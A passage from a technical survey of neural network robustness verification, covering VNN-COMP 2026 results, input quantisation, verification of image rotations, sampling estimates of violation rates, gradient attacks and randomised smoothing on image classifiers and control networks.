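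The formulas in the competition had between 2 and 100 variables. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 (about 10^30) possible assignments, yet four verifiers solved all 100 problems in 2026, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. NP-completeness limits what an algorithm can guarantee for all networks, but it does not make any particular network hard or set a size beyond which verification fails.

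Having few inputs also limits the number of neuron splits. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches between active and inactive across a straight line. A hundred lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 pieces, so at most 5,051 of the 2^100 combinations of active and inactive units can occur. Deeper networks can have many more pieces, but most combinations still never occur.

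### Aircraft and control networks

Early verifiers took from seconds to days to check properties of the five-input ACAS Xu networks, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyRAT can split inputs on small networks and splits neurons on larger ones.

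Verifiers also did well on other networks with few inputs. The table gives the 2026 results of the most successful verifier on each set. The properties concern safe or bounded outputs more often than stable labels, but the search is the same.

| Test set | Inputs | Largest network | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 67 million parameters | 32 of 32 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 2 to 6 | 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
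| Aircraft taxiing | 4 | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Quadrotor stability | 6 | 275 | 80 of 80 |

The lattice networks are easier to verify than their size suggests, because many of their weights are zero. The quadrotor network, the smallest in the table, was the hardest for most verifiers. Only Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the set, solved all 80 problems, and the next best verifier solved nine. Having few inputs therefore helps a great deal but does not guarantee success.

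The number of inputs can also grow when a network controls a system over time. Akinwande and colleagues allow a new disturbance at every time step, and each one adds inputs. For example, a system with six state variables and a disturbance to each variable at each of 20 steps has 6 + 6 × 20 = 126 inputs. They report that current solvers cannot handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems.

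### Rounding the inputs

If each input can take only a few values, a program can run the network on every combination. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) makes this possible by adding a first layer that rounds each input to one of a fixed set of levels. Inputs that round to the same levels get the same scores and therefore the same label. DLV needed steps small enough not to skip over a label change, and with rounded inputs a step of one level is always small enough.

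If each of five inputs has 40 levels, there are 40^5 combinations, about 102 million, which a computer could check in under two minutes at a million runs per second. A region that touches only three levels of each input needs 243 runs. The program must include every level that some point in the region rounds to, even if that level lies just outside the region.

The levels can be unevenly spaced. For the distance between two aircraft, Jia and Rinard use unevenly spaced values from Julian and Kochenderfer's earlier source code. Rounding suits ACAS Xu because its developers trained the networks to imitate a table of precomputed advice, so rounding an input amounts to looking up the nearest entry.

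The proof applies to the network with the rounding layer, so the aircraft must use that version. Rounding also throws away detail, and full images would still have far too many combinations to check.

### Image changes with few parameters

Rotating an image changes most of its pixels, but one number, the angle, determines all the changes, so a verifier can split the range of angles instead of the range of every pixel. Cutting rotations of up to 5 degrees either way into steps of 0.01 degrees gives 1,000 cells, whatever the size of the image. Adding a second parameter with 1,000 steps, such as brightness, would give a million cells.

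Pei and colleagues (2017) found a way to check some of these changes exactly. A simple rotation routine copies each new pixel from the nearest position in the original image, so the result changes only at certain angles. Their program, VeriVis, covers every angle in the range by running the classifier once for each interval between those angles. The number of intervals grows polynomially with the size of the image. Because VeriVis only runs the classifier, Pei and colleagues could test it on 15 vision systems, including commercial services whose weights they could not see. On average, it verified the properties for about 32 per cent of the test images.

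Many image programs blend neighbouring pixels instead of copying the nearest one. Brightness then varies continuously with the angle, so a finite list of images no longer covers every rotation. A verifier can compute the range of each pixel's brightness over a small interval of angles and pass the resulting box to an ordinary verifier, but the box also contains images that no rotation produces.

Suppose, for example, that as the angle θ goes from −5 to 5 degrees, one pixel brightens as 0.5 + 0.06θ and another darkens as 0.5 − 0.06θ. Let the margin be their sum minus 0.9. The sum is always 1, so the true margin is 0.1. But each pixel ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and a box that bounds the pixels separately gives a lower bound of 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.5 on the margin. Splitting the range of angles into seven equal cells raises this bound above zero in every cell.

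Balunović and colleagues (2019) reduce the need for such cuts by bounding each pixel's value with linear functions of the angle. In the example, these bounds match the pixel values exactly and the θ terms cancel, so one cell is enough to prove that the margin is 0.1. Real pixel values don't change linearly with the angle, so the method fits candidate lines to sampled angles, then shifts them until they bound the pixel's value at every angle in the cell. It can also handle rotation combined with other changes, such as scaling.

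Mohapatra and colleagues (2020) add layers to the network that take a parameter, such as an amount of brightness, and produce the changed image for the classifier. A standard verifier can then bound the whole network over a range of the parameter, and splitting that range tightens the bounds. This avoids having to verify a full L∞ region to cover a simple brightness change. Adding 0.2 to every pixel is an L∞ change of 0.2, and the full region of that radius also contains every other pattern of changes up to that size.

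A generative network can represent changes that are hard to write as formulas. One VNN-COMP benchmark set connects a digit classifier to a generator that shears handwritten digits. The combined network has 792 inputs, but 784 of them presumably describe the fixed original image, which leaves eight to vary. Six verifiers solved all 72 problems in 2026, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. These proofs cover only the images the generator can produce.

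Another set of problems covers camera movements, such as a shift of 0.01 millimetres or a turn of 0.00025 degrees, in images with 5,376 values. These values change together as the camera moves in one direction, but the problem files give only the range of each value, so verifiers must treat all 5,376 as independent. Three verifiers solved 99 of the 100 problems, though the movements were very small.

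### Full images

When every pixel can vary separately, verifiers mostly split neurons. Splitting can finish even with thousands of pixels if the region is small enough to leave few neurons unstable, so the number of unstable neurons matters more than the number of pixels. The VNN-COMP benchmark Relusplitter tests this with networks rewritten to have more unstable neurons but compute the same function. PyRAT solved 94 of the 120 problems, while two other verifiers solved them all.

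VNN-COMP gives the broadest recent comparison of verifiers. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets none for a timeout. The organisers run all verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost, and the time limits for each test set usually add up to at most six hours.

α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. NeuralSAT came second in 2025 and PyRAT third. The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 3,373 problems in its main track. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant, combining several known techniques with a new branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. PyRAT solved 2,679 problems and NeuralSAT 2,637.

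The overall figure is a poor guide to performance on images, because nearly a third of the problems came from one set of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs. The table shows results on seven sets of image classifiers. The TinyImageNet row is for Vibecheck, which had the best result there, and the other rows are for α,β-CROWN.

| Test set | Network | Input values | Average time limit | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
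|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 | 0.6 to 1.1 million parameters | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| Networks trained for certification | 7-layer networks | 3,072 or more | 6 min | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
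| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16 but left 77 problems unsolved on transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters, so network size alone does not explain these results. Attention multiplies together quantities that vary with the input, which makes it harder to bound than a ReLU. The VGG16 problems ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values.

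The choice of problems also affects the percentages. The organisers of the CIFAR-100 set left out images that a single quick bound computation could certify and kept a small proportion with known adversarial examples. Solving 160 of 200 problems therefore does not mean that α,β-CROWN would settle 80 per cent of ordinary test images.

Another entrant, SuperSimple, solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems without splitting, although it took part in fewer test sets than α,β-CROWN. It runs an attack, then computes bounds over the whole region in two ways, and stops if neither gives a proof. On CIFAR-100 it found all 33 counterexamples but no proofs, so all 127 of α,β-CROWN's proofs there needed splitting or some other extra computation.

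On the vision transformers, ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's result needs caution because the organisers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, so a false proof would be hard to detect. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

### When the time runs out

The networks trained for certification come from a larger experiment that better represents ordinary test images. Kaulen trained six classifiers with a method that tightens bounds, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or about 5 per cent. Run one after another, those timeouts alone take nearly 35 days.

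The share of images that timed out varied greatly between networks. For a wide CIFAR-10 network at an L∞ radius of 2/255, α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.3 per cent of images. It certified 60.3 per cent as correctly labelled and robust, so the true robust share could be as high as 74.6 per cent. For a wide network trained for a radius of 8/255, it timed out on only 1.3 per cent of images, despite the larger region. Training can make verification easier, but this network labelled only 57.7 per cent of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 85.4 per cent for the other.

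For the competition, Kaulen chose ten problems from each of the six classifiers, including three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. The 22 unsolved problems in the table therefore come from a sample weighted towards hard cases. Some would be solved with longer time limits, but there is no reliable way to predict how long a given case will take.

### Cutting the cost

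Similar images in a test set may share much of the work of verification. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen developed BaVerLy, a verifier that checks several regions together:

1. Choose images with the same label that activate mostly the same neurons.
2. Compute bounds for each image's region separately up to an intermediate layer.
3. Combine the results and verify the remaining layers once for the whole group.
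4. If the proof fails, take out the region that may contain an adversarial example and check it separately. Continue with the rest of the group, reusing the earlier results.

Grouping poorly matched regions can slow verification. Suppose a neuron's input lies between −3 and −1 for one region and between 1 and 3 for another. The neuron needs no split in either region, but combining them gives a range from −3 to 3, which makes the neuron unstable and can double the number of cases. Image similarity is a poor guide to which regions to group, so BaVerLy compares which neurons the images activate and learns the best group size as it runs.

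On fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking each region separately. The largest speed-up was 4.1 times, which cut one analysis from 24 hours to 6. This saves time across a test set, but checking any one region can still take exponential time in the worst case.

In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) save time by trying a fast verifier first and a slower one only where the first fails. Both verifiers are incomplete but sound, so a proof from either is enough. In one MNIST test, the combination took 72 minutes, compared with 156 for the slower verifier alone. It also certified 36 per cent of the images rather than 22, because the slower verifier sometimes failed to reach a solution. Attacks showed that at most 48 per cent of the images could be robust, so another 12 per cent remained undecided.

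ReluVal avoids some splits where the output is monotone in an input, meaning that it only rises or only falls as the input increases. If the margin is monotone in every input, one run of the network at the corner where the margin is lowest can certify a whole box, even with thousands of inputs. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses a related property to prove that physical systems stay out of unsafe states. In a monotone system, raising a state variable or an input never lowers any part of the next state, so checks at the boundaries of finitely many cells can replace a dense search of the whole space.

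Under certain assumptions about the cells, the number of simulator runs grows in proportion to the number of state variables. Alavi and colleagues certified an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. The result does not apply directly to image classifiers, because brightening a pixel can make one label more likely in one image and a different label more likely in another. Their theorem also requires that raising any variable of an unsafe state gives another unsafe state.

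Monotonicity can still help inside an ordinary classifier. Liu, Xing and colleagues rewrite a network, at most doubling its size, so that raising any one hidden unit can only push the output in one direction. Their program, NARv, then merges units that push the output in the same direction, choosing weights so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. A proof that the smaller network's output stays below a limit therefore also holds for the original. If a counterexample for the smaller network is not one for the original, NARv refines the network instead of the input region, by splitting some merged units or restoring ones it removed.

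Merging too much makes the smaller network inaccurate. In one small example, merging two units raised the output at one input from 5 to 15, while replacing one unit with its highest possible value raised it only to 7. In tests on ACAS Xu, MNIST and CIFAR-10, verification time fell by up to 86.3 per cent with Marabou and 78.0 per cent with another verifier, Planet.

### The largest certified networks

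VGG16 is the largest network in the 2026 competition, where α,β-CROWN proved properties of it over continuous regions of the input. DLV had searched only part of one of its layers. But the VGG16 set contains only 18 problems, and in some of them only a few pixels can vary, so the results don't show how many ordinary images α,β-CROWN could certify at a useful radius.

VGG16 is also an old design. The vision transformers in the competition are much closer in structure to newer models, but they have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The smallest model in the 2020 paper that introduced vision transformers had 86 million, more than a thousand times as many. The competition models also use a simpler form of normalisation to make verification easier, and they label only about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

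The gap is similar for object detection. The competition includes a version of YOLOv2, a network that finds and labels objects in a picture. This version has a much smaller network in place of the main part and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, whereas the standard YOLOv2 takes images of 416 by 416, which have 64 times as many pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties, each of which requires at least one predicted box to keep identifying the same object.

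Network size is much less of an obstacle when the change has only one parameter. VeriVis could check rotations on full-sized networks because it only had to run the network once for each distinct rotated image. No comparable shortcut exists for arbitrary changes to every pixel.

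## What can random sampling and attacks establish about the same region?

A developer can still run the classifier at points in the region when a verifier runs out of time or the network's weights are unavailable. Random points give an estimate of how much of the region has a different label, and an attack may find an adversarial example. Neither can prove that the label is the same everywhere in the region. Randomised smoothing turns random samples into a certificate, but only for a modified version of the classifier.

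### Counting clean samples

The violation rate is the share of the region, under a stated distribution, that receives a different label from the original input. If the rate is p, then n independent random points from that distribution all keep the original label with probability (1 − p)^n. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1 per cent rate and 100 points. All 100 keep the original label about 37 per cent of the time, so finding no violation in 100 points is poor evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent.

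For a claim at 95 per cent confidence, the limit is the rate at which a clean run has a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n. After 10,000 samples without a violation, the violation rate could still be as high as 0.03 per cent.

The 95 per cent describes the procedure. If the true rate is above the limit, a clean run happens less than 5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent is not the probability that this particular network's rate is below the limit.

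The formula does not include the number of pixels or the size of the network, so sampling works on networks that no verifier can handle. The time needed depends on the rate the developer wants to rule out. The table assumes 70.9 milliseconds per image, a time that *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) cites for a 152-layer classifier.

| Clean samples | Highest rate left open | Time, one image after another |
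|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 21 seconds |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 12 minutes |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 2.5 days |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 6.7 years |

Safety engineers work with rates as low as the one in the last row. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites an aviation limit of one failure per billion operating hours for functions such as flight control. A system that labels 30 images a second handles 108,000 an hour, so if every wrong label counted as a failure, the limit per image would be about 10^−14.

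### What random points miss

Suppose a label changes only when ten particular pixels are all in the top 5 per cent of their ranges. A uniformly sampled image has a probability of 0.05^10, or about 10^−13, of meeting this condition. A computer that ran the network a million times a second would take about four months, on average, to find one such image.

Of the roughly 10^1339 images in the opening section's region, about 10^1326 would still be adversarial. Anyone who knew which ten pixels mattered could produce an adversarial image immediately.

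Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, explain why random noise is less harmful than a change chosen to alter the label. Suppose the boundary between two labels is flat. The shortest way to change the label is to move straight towards the boundary, but in n dimensions only about 1/√n of a movement in a random direction goes that way. To change the label, random noise therefore has to be about √n times as large in L2 norm as the worst-case change. The factor is 28 for an MNIST image and about 390 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

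Suppose an L2 region surrounds a 784-pixel image and a flat decision boundary lies a fifth of the way from the centre to the edge. For random points in the region, displacement towards the boundary approximately follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/28 of the radius. The boundary is therefore 5.6 standard deviations away, and only about one random point in 100 million lies beyond it. A million random samples would probably contain no violations, even though the region's radius is five times the maximum safe radius.

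Fawzi and colleagues prove that the √n rule also holds for smooth curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They also consider an adversary who can choose the worst change, but only within m randomly selected directions. The change then has to be about √(n/m) times the worst-case distance. When m is 1 per cent of n, this factor is 10.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four image classifiers, including VGG-19 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. With m at 1 per cent of n, the average ratio was between 10.4 and 11, against a predicted 10. These tests support the rule for random groups of directions. The theorem is much looser for a single random direction, the case that matters for plain noise. They illustrate that case with one image.

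### Reaching rare failures in stages

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate very low violation rates with multi-level splitting, a technique that physicists developed around 1950 to estimate the transmission of particles. It breaks one very rare event into a series of common ones:

1. Draw a set of random points in the region, such as 10,000, and compute the margin at each.
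2. Find the margin that separates the lowest tenth of the points from the rest. This is the new level.
3. Keep the lowest tenth and replace the others with copies of them.
4. Move each copy by a random walk that rejects any step out of the region or above the level. The copies spread out over the part of the region where the margin is below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the fractions together.

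Each round keeps a tenth of the points, so estimating a violation rate of 10^−13 takes 13 rounds. With 10,000 points and 1,000 steps in each random walk, this takes about 130 million runs of the network. Plain sampling would need about 10^13 runs to find one violation.

If the region contains no adversarial example, the level never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum (e^−250, or about 10^−109, in one experiment) and report a rate of zero. That zero is a statistical judgement, while a positive estimate is firmer because the method has found actual adversarial examples.

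One test of splitting used 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A verifier had already shown that 172 of them could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion points missed eight. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. On an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, splitting took between 5 and 15 minutes per estimate and agreed with plain sampling wherever violations were common enough to compare the two.

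The estimate is unbiased if the margin varies continuously over the random points and the random walks sample each level perfectly. Real walks are finite, so they only approximate perfect sampling. Splitting also needs the margin to fall gradually towards a violation. In the three-unit network from the opening section, the margin is 1 everywhere except in a dip between 0.5 and 0.7. If that dip were a million times narrower, all 10,000 starting points would probably have a margin of 1. There would then be no lowest tenth to select, and nothing would steer the walks towards the dip.

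### Testing against a tolerance

A developer may only need to know whether the violation rate is below some acceptable value θ. Baluta and colleagues built PROVERO to check this. The user supplies θ, a small gap η and an error probability δ. If the rate is at most θ, PROVERO returns "Yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If the rate is above θ + η, it returns "No" with at least the same probability. Between the two values, either answer is acceptable. The guarantee assumes only that the samples are independent.

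Estimating the rate closely enough to answer takes a great many samples. For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the standard formula requires 55 million. But if the true rate is 0.3, far fewer are enough to show that it is above 0.1. PROVERO takes advantage of this by testing pairs of widely separated rates first. To distinguish a rate of at most a from one above b, it draws

N = (√(3a) + √(2b))² · ln(1/δ) / (b − a)²

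samples. That is about 870 for rates of 0.15 and 0.25, but 4.6 million for 0.1 and 0.101. If a wide pair gives no answer, PROVERO halves the gap and tries again, sharing the error probability δ among all the tests it might run. With a true rate of 0.3, it needed 4,246 samples.

Baluta and colleagues call this procedure sound in the sense that each kind of error has a probability of at most δ. PROVERO is designed to return "Yes" even for a region that contains an adversarial example, if the violation rate is low enough. With θ = 0.001, a typical setting in their experiments, it would almost always return "Yes" for the region in which ten bright pixels change the label.

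They also used PROVERO to find the largest radius at which the violation rate stays below 0.001. This radius was strongly correlated with the distances at which attacks succeeded. For projected gradient descent, the correlation across images was 0.96 on one MNIST network and 0.77 on another. This correlation can help compare images or networks, but there may still be violations within the radius.

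The violation rate and the maximum safe radius can also rank two networks in opposite orders. Baluta and colleagues draw one classifier whose nearest adversarial example is far away but which mislabels most of the region, and another that mislabels only a sliver close to the input. The second has a smaller safe radius and a lower violation rate.

Li and colleagues replace the series of tests with a single test that checks the evidence as it accumulates. An ordinary 95 per cent interval gives wrong answers more than 5 per cent of the time if it is checked repeatedly and sampling stops when the result looks favourable. Their method widens the intervals to correct for this. It also returns "None" when the samples support neither answer, including when the rate lies between θ and θ + η. In searches for the largest acceptable radius, a baseline that tested a series of intervals, as PROVERO does,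 used 3.6 to 4.2 times as many samples as their method.

### Extrapolating from a fitted curve

*RoMA* (Robustness Measurement and Assessment; Levy and Katz, 2021) uses far fewer samples by assuming that the network's confidence scores follow a known distribution. It draws about 1,000 random points around an input and records, for each point, the network's highest confidence in any label other than the original one. It then tests whether these values are normally distributed. If they are, their mean and standard deviation can be used to calculate how often the value will exceed a chosen threshold, even if no sampled point exceeded it.

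In their example, the mean is 0.499 and the standard deviation is 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a robustness score of 95.91 per cent.

Levy and Katz count a changed label against this score only if the network's confidence in it reaches the threshold, because they expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when confidence is low. The share of the region that keeps its label is therefore smaller than 95.91 per cent. A network's confidences add up to 1, so any other label with a confidence above 0.5 replaces the original. On the fitted curve this happens at about 49 per cent of the random points, so about half the region around this image violates local robustness as it is defined elsewhere.

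Raw confidence values passed the test for normality for fewer than 13 per cent of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For the rest, RoMA applies the Box-Cox transformation, which raises each value to a power chosen to make the distribution closer to normal, and then repeats the test. If the values still fail, RoMA returns no score. RoMA returned a score for 82 per cent of cases in one experiment and 90 per cent in another.

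Levy and Katz say that the normality test guarantees the soundness of the scores. That claim is too strong, because a test on 1,000 points can detect problems only where the points fall. Suppose one random input in 100,000 lies in a separate pocket with very high confidence in the wrong label. A thousand samples would miss the pocket 99 per cent of the time, and the fitted curve could put the violation rate far below one in 100,000. The assumption matters most for the rare failures that make RoMA attractive in the first place. (Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, report errors of at most 1 per cent against exact counts on small networks.)

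RoMA is more convincing for comparing groups of ordinary cases. Levy and Katz scored all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 37 minutes. The average probability of a confident error under random noise was 2.9 per cent for cats and 0.6 per cent for trucks. They suggest that a developer could set different limits for different classes, such as a stricter one for stop signs than for parking signs.

### Searching for the worst point

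An attack uses each result to choose the next point. Projected gradient descent, the attack that Charon runs in each cell, starts at or near the original input and repeats the step

x ← clip(x − a · sign(∇g(x)))

Here g is the margin, ∇g is its slope with respect to each pixel, and a is the step size. Under L∞, every pixel moves by a in whichever direction lowers the margin, and "clip" moves any pixel that has left the region back to its edge. Suppose the margin falls as each of the ten critical pixels gets brighter. With a step of a tenth of the radius, all ten rise together and reach the top of their ranges in ten steps, whereas random sampling would need about 10^13 tries.

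A successful attack puts an upper limit on the maximum safe radius. An attack that finds nothing within a distance of 0.3 sets no lower limit, because it may have missed an adversarial example at 0.1. In the three-unit network, every hidden unit is inactive at x = 0, so the slope is zero and a gradient attack that starts there never moves, although the label changes at 0.55. Restarting from random points helps, because the attack succeeds whenever it starts between 0.5 and 0.7 and takes small enough steps. That range is a tenth of the region from −1 to 1, so 20 random starts would all miss it about 12 per cent of the time.

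AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks to reduce the chance of being misled by a weak one. One of the four uses only the network's scores, not its gradients. In one comparison in Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), the attacks ran for 100 iterations with five restarts. A standard set of attacks makes results easier to compare, but even if every attack fails, the network may still misclassify a point they did not try.

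Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees* that, across a test set, the share of images that are correctly labelled and survive an attack is an upper limit on the share that are truly robust. Ranking networks by this limit can put them in the wrong order, because a network trained against one attack may resist it unusually well while remaining vulnerable to others. Baluta and colleagues note that attacks keep improving, so a figure obtained with today's attacks may fall later even if the network does not change.

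Some researchers have tried to estimate a lower bound on the safe radius by sampling slopes, but Webb and colleagues note that one such estimate, CLEVER, often exceeded the distance to a known adversarial example.

### Certifying a smoothed classifier

Randomised smoothing changes the classifier so that its label depends on the average behaviour of the network, which sampling can measure well. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to an input many times, runs the original network on every noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. If p is above one half, the smoothed label cannot change within an L2 distance of

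R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the certified radius is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the case of a flat boundary. If noisy copies of the input stay on the original side with probability p, the boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away. An input moved that far sits on the boundary, with half its noisy copies on each side, and moving it further in the same direction changes the majority. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for a given p, no network can lose its majority over a shorter distance.

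*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses another proof, by Salman and colleagues, that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. This is the Lipschitz argument used for grids, applied to a single grid point. The noise level σ fixes the Lipschitz constant in advance, so the method works on any classifier without a bound on the network's own rate of change.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates a lower limit from samples. If 300 noisy copies all get the same label, the 3/n rule gives p ≥ 0.99 at 95 per cent confidence, which yields the radius of 1.16. The certificate is therefore wrong with a probability of at most 5 per cent. Developers usually choose a much smaller error probability, but even at 0.1 per cent per image, a test set of 10,000 images could have up to ten wrong certificates on average.

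Rare adversarial examples of the original network don't change the smoothed network's prediction, because if only 10^−13 of the noisy copies get another label, they cannot affect a majority vote. But the certificate applies only to the smoothed network, which has to run the original network many times for each prediction. The original network may still have adversarial examples inside the certified radius.

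The certificate also covers less than its radius may suggest when every pixel can change. An L2 ball of radius 1.16 contains an L∞ ball of radius 1.16/√n, where n is the number of input values. That is about 10 grey levels for a 784-pixel image, but less than one for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

Increasing σ raises the radius, but too much noise stops the network from recognising the image. With 100,000 samples and an error probability of 0.1 per cent, even a unanimous vote proves only that p is at least 0.99993. This limits the radius to 3.8σ, so σ = 0.25 cannot certify a radius of 1, however easy the image is to classify. Removing the noise before classification can let the network tolerate more of it. Sun and colleagues credit diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, with the best earlier results at small radii.

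Sun and colleagues then let σ vary from image to image. Without any constraint, this breaks the proof, because a nearby input might get a different σ and so a different smoothed classifier. They prove that σ only has to stay constant within the certified region. They train a second network to choose σ from a fixed list of values, smooth that network too, and certify the distance within which its choice cannot change. The final radius is the smaller of this distance and the one certified for the label. For example, if the choice of σ is certified up to 0.8 and the label up to 1.16, the final radius is 0.8. The error probabilities of the two certificates add up.

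On CIFAR-10, this certified the correct label for 15.6, 20.0 and 15.7 per cent more images than earlier methods with varying noise, at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. On ImageNet, the relative gains were 8.6, 17.1 and 9.1 per cent at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Predictions took about 60 per cent more computation than with ordinary smoothing.

### Noise or an adversary?

Researchers disagree about whether developers should aim for proofs or low violation rates. Much of the disagreement concerns what might change the input.

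Levy and Katz are concerned with input errors caused by things like scratches on a lens and faults in communication. They compare a network to a jet engine, which engineers know will sometimes fail. Regulators accept the engine because its manufacturer can show that failures are rare enough for the whole aircraft to remain safe. Webb and colleagues add that a large network will almost certainly have some adversarial examples, and that a verifier doesn't show how common they are by finding one. A manufacturer deciding whether to use a network in a self-driving car would want to know whether errors affect one input in a hundred or one in a billion.

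Levy and Perl propose regulating AI systems on this basis. A public authority would set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs, and RoMA would then test whether a system stays within that probability over that range. They argue that existing rules, including the EU's AI Act, require developers to control risk without stating how much risk is acceptable.

Mu and Lim object that any tolerance needs its own justification and that the resulting claims are hard to interpret. A sampled guarantee concerns the probability of error under noise, whether that probability is below a tolerance, and the tester's confidence that it is. A developer has to choose and defend a value at each stage.

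The choice of distribution can matter even more. Most of these experiments change every pixel independently, and real disturbances rarely do that. Suppose each pixel of a 784-pixel image changes by a uniformly random amount of up to 0.1 in either direction. The changes nearly cancel, so the average brightness typically moves by only 0.002. Dimming the whole image by 0.05 stays well inside the region, but it shifts the average brightness by about 24 of the sampler's standard deviations. A network could fail whenever the light is slightly dimmer and still have a measured violation rate of zero, so a developer has to sample changes in lighting to test for this failure.

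The violation rate matters little when an adversary can choose the input, because the adversary needs only one adversarial example and can reuse it. Webb and colleagues concede that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more in that case, and that their method may miss counterexamples an adversary could find. Levy and Perl exclude malicious attacks from their certificates. A low violation rate cannot replace a proof against these threats, and a failed attack shows only that the methods tried did not find a counterexample.

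A certificate also covers noise, since a region without adversarial examples has a violation rate of zero under every distribution. The case for accepting a violation rate instead therefore depends on how much computation the proof takes. The VGG16 proofs in the 2026 competition show that formal verification can now go beyond the few thousand neurons that Levy and Perl give as its practical limit. But for a network as large as VGG16 and a region in which every pixel can change by a visible amount, a violation rate may be the only guarantee a developer can obtain without modifying the classifier.

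## How far do certificates and tests agree on the same networks?

Researchers can run tests and verifiers on the same input region and compare the results if the network is small enough. If a verifier certifies a region and an attack then finds an adversarial example in it, one of the programs is faulty. Otherwise, the comparison shows how many cases remain undecided and how close sampled estimates are to exact figures.

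### DLV against two attacks

Huang and colleagues compared DLV with two attacks on 500 randomly chosen MNIST images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel once by an amount ε, using the gradient to choose a direction likely to change the label. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) changes only the pixels with the most influence on the scores, by an amount that depends on a setting θ.

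DLV ran as a single-path search in the first hidden layer, and such a search cannot prove an image safe. The table therefore compares three searches for adversarial examples and does not show how proofs compare with tests.

| Search | Setting | Labels changed | Mean L2 distance | Mean L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| FGSM | ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
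| FGSM | ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 75 units | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DLV | 150 units | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV | 450 units | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| JSMA | θ = 0.1 | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| JSMA | θ = 0.4 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

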